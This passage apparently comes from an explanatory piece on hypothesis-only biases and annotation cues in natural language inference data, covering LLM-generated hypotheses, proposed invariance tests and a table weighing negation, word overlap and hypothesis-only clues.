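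Replacing crowdworkers with language models doesn't solve the problem, because the models can reproduce the cues when they write data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could often predict the label from a language model's hypothesis alone. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' hypotheses share some cues that differ from SNLI's.

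A useful test of a current model would change the premise while keeping the hypothesis fixed, and separately reword the hypothesis without changing its relation to the premise. It would need new sentences, because SNLI, MNLI and HANS have been public for years and may be in the model's training data.

### A verdict on each cue

| Cue | Reading under which invariance is wrong | Reading under which invariance is right |
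|---|---|---|
| Negation | The word "not": removing it often changes the label | The writer's habit: another hypothesis with the same label could do without negation |
| Word overlap | The shared words themselves: replacing them often changes who did what | The amount of overlap, when a rewording preserves the relation between the sentences |
| Hypothesis-only clues | The premise, or words such as "sleeping": changing either can change the label | The length of the hypothesis, or the writer's choice among hypotheses with the same label |

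Every edit in the right-hand column leaves the correct label unchanged, so a model that was always right would pass without any special training. Invariance is useful here because real models make mistakes, and these edits can reveal which of the writers' habits the models have learned.
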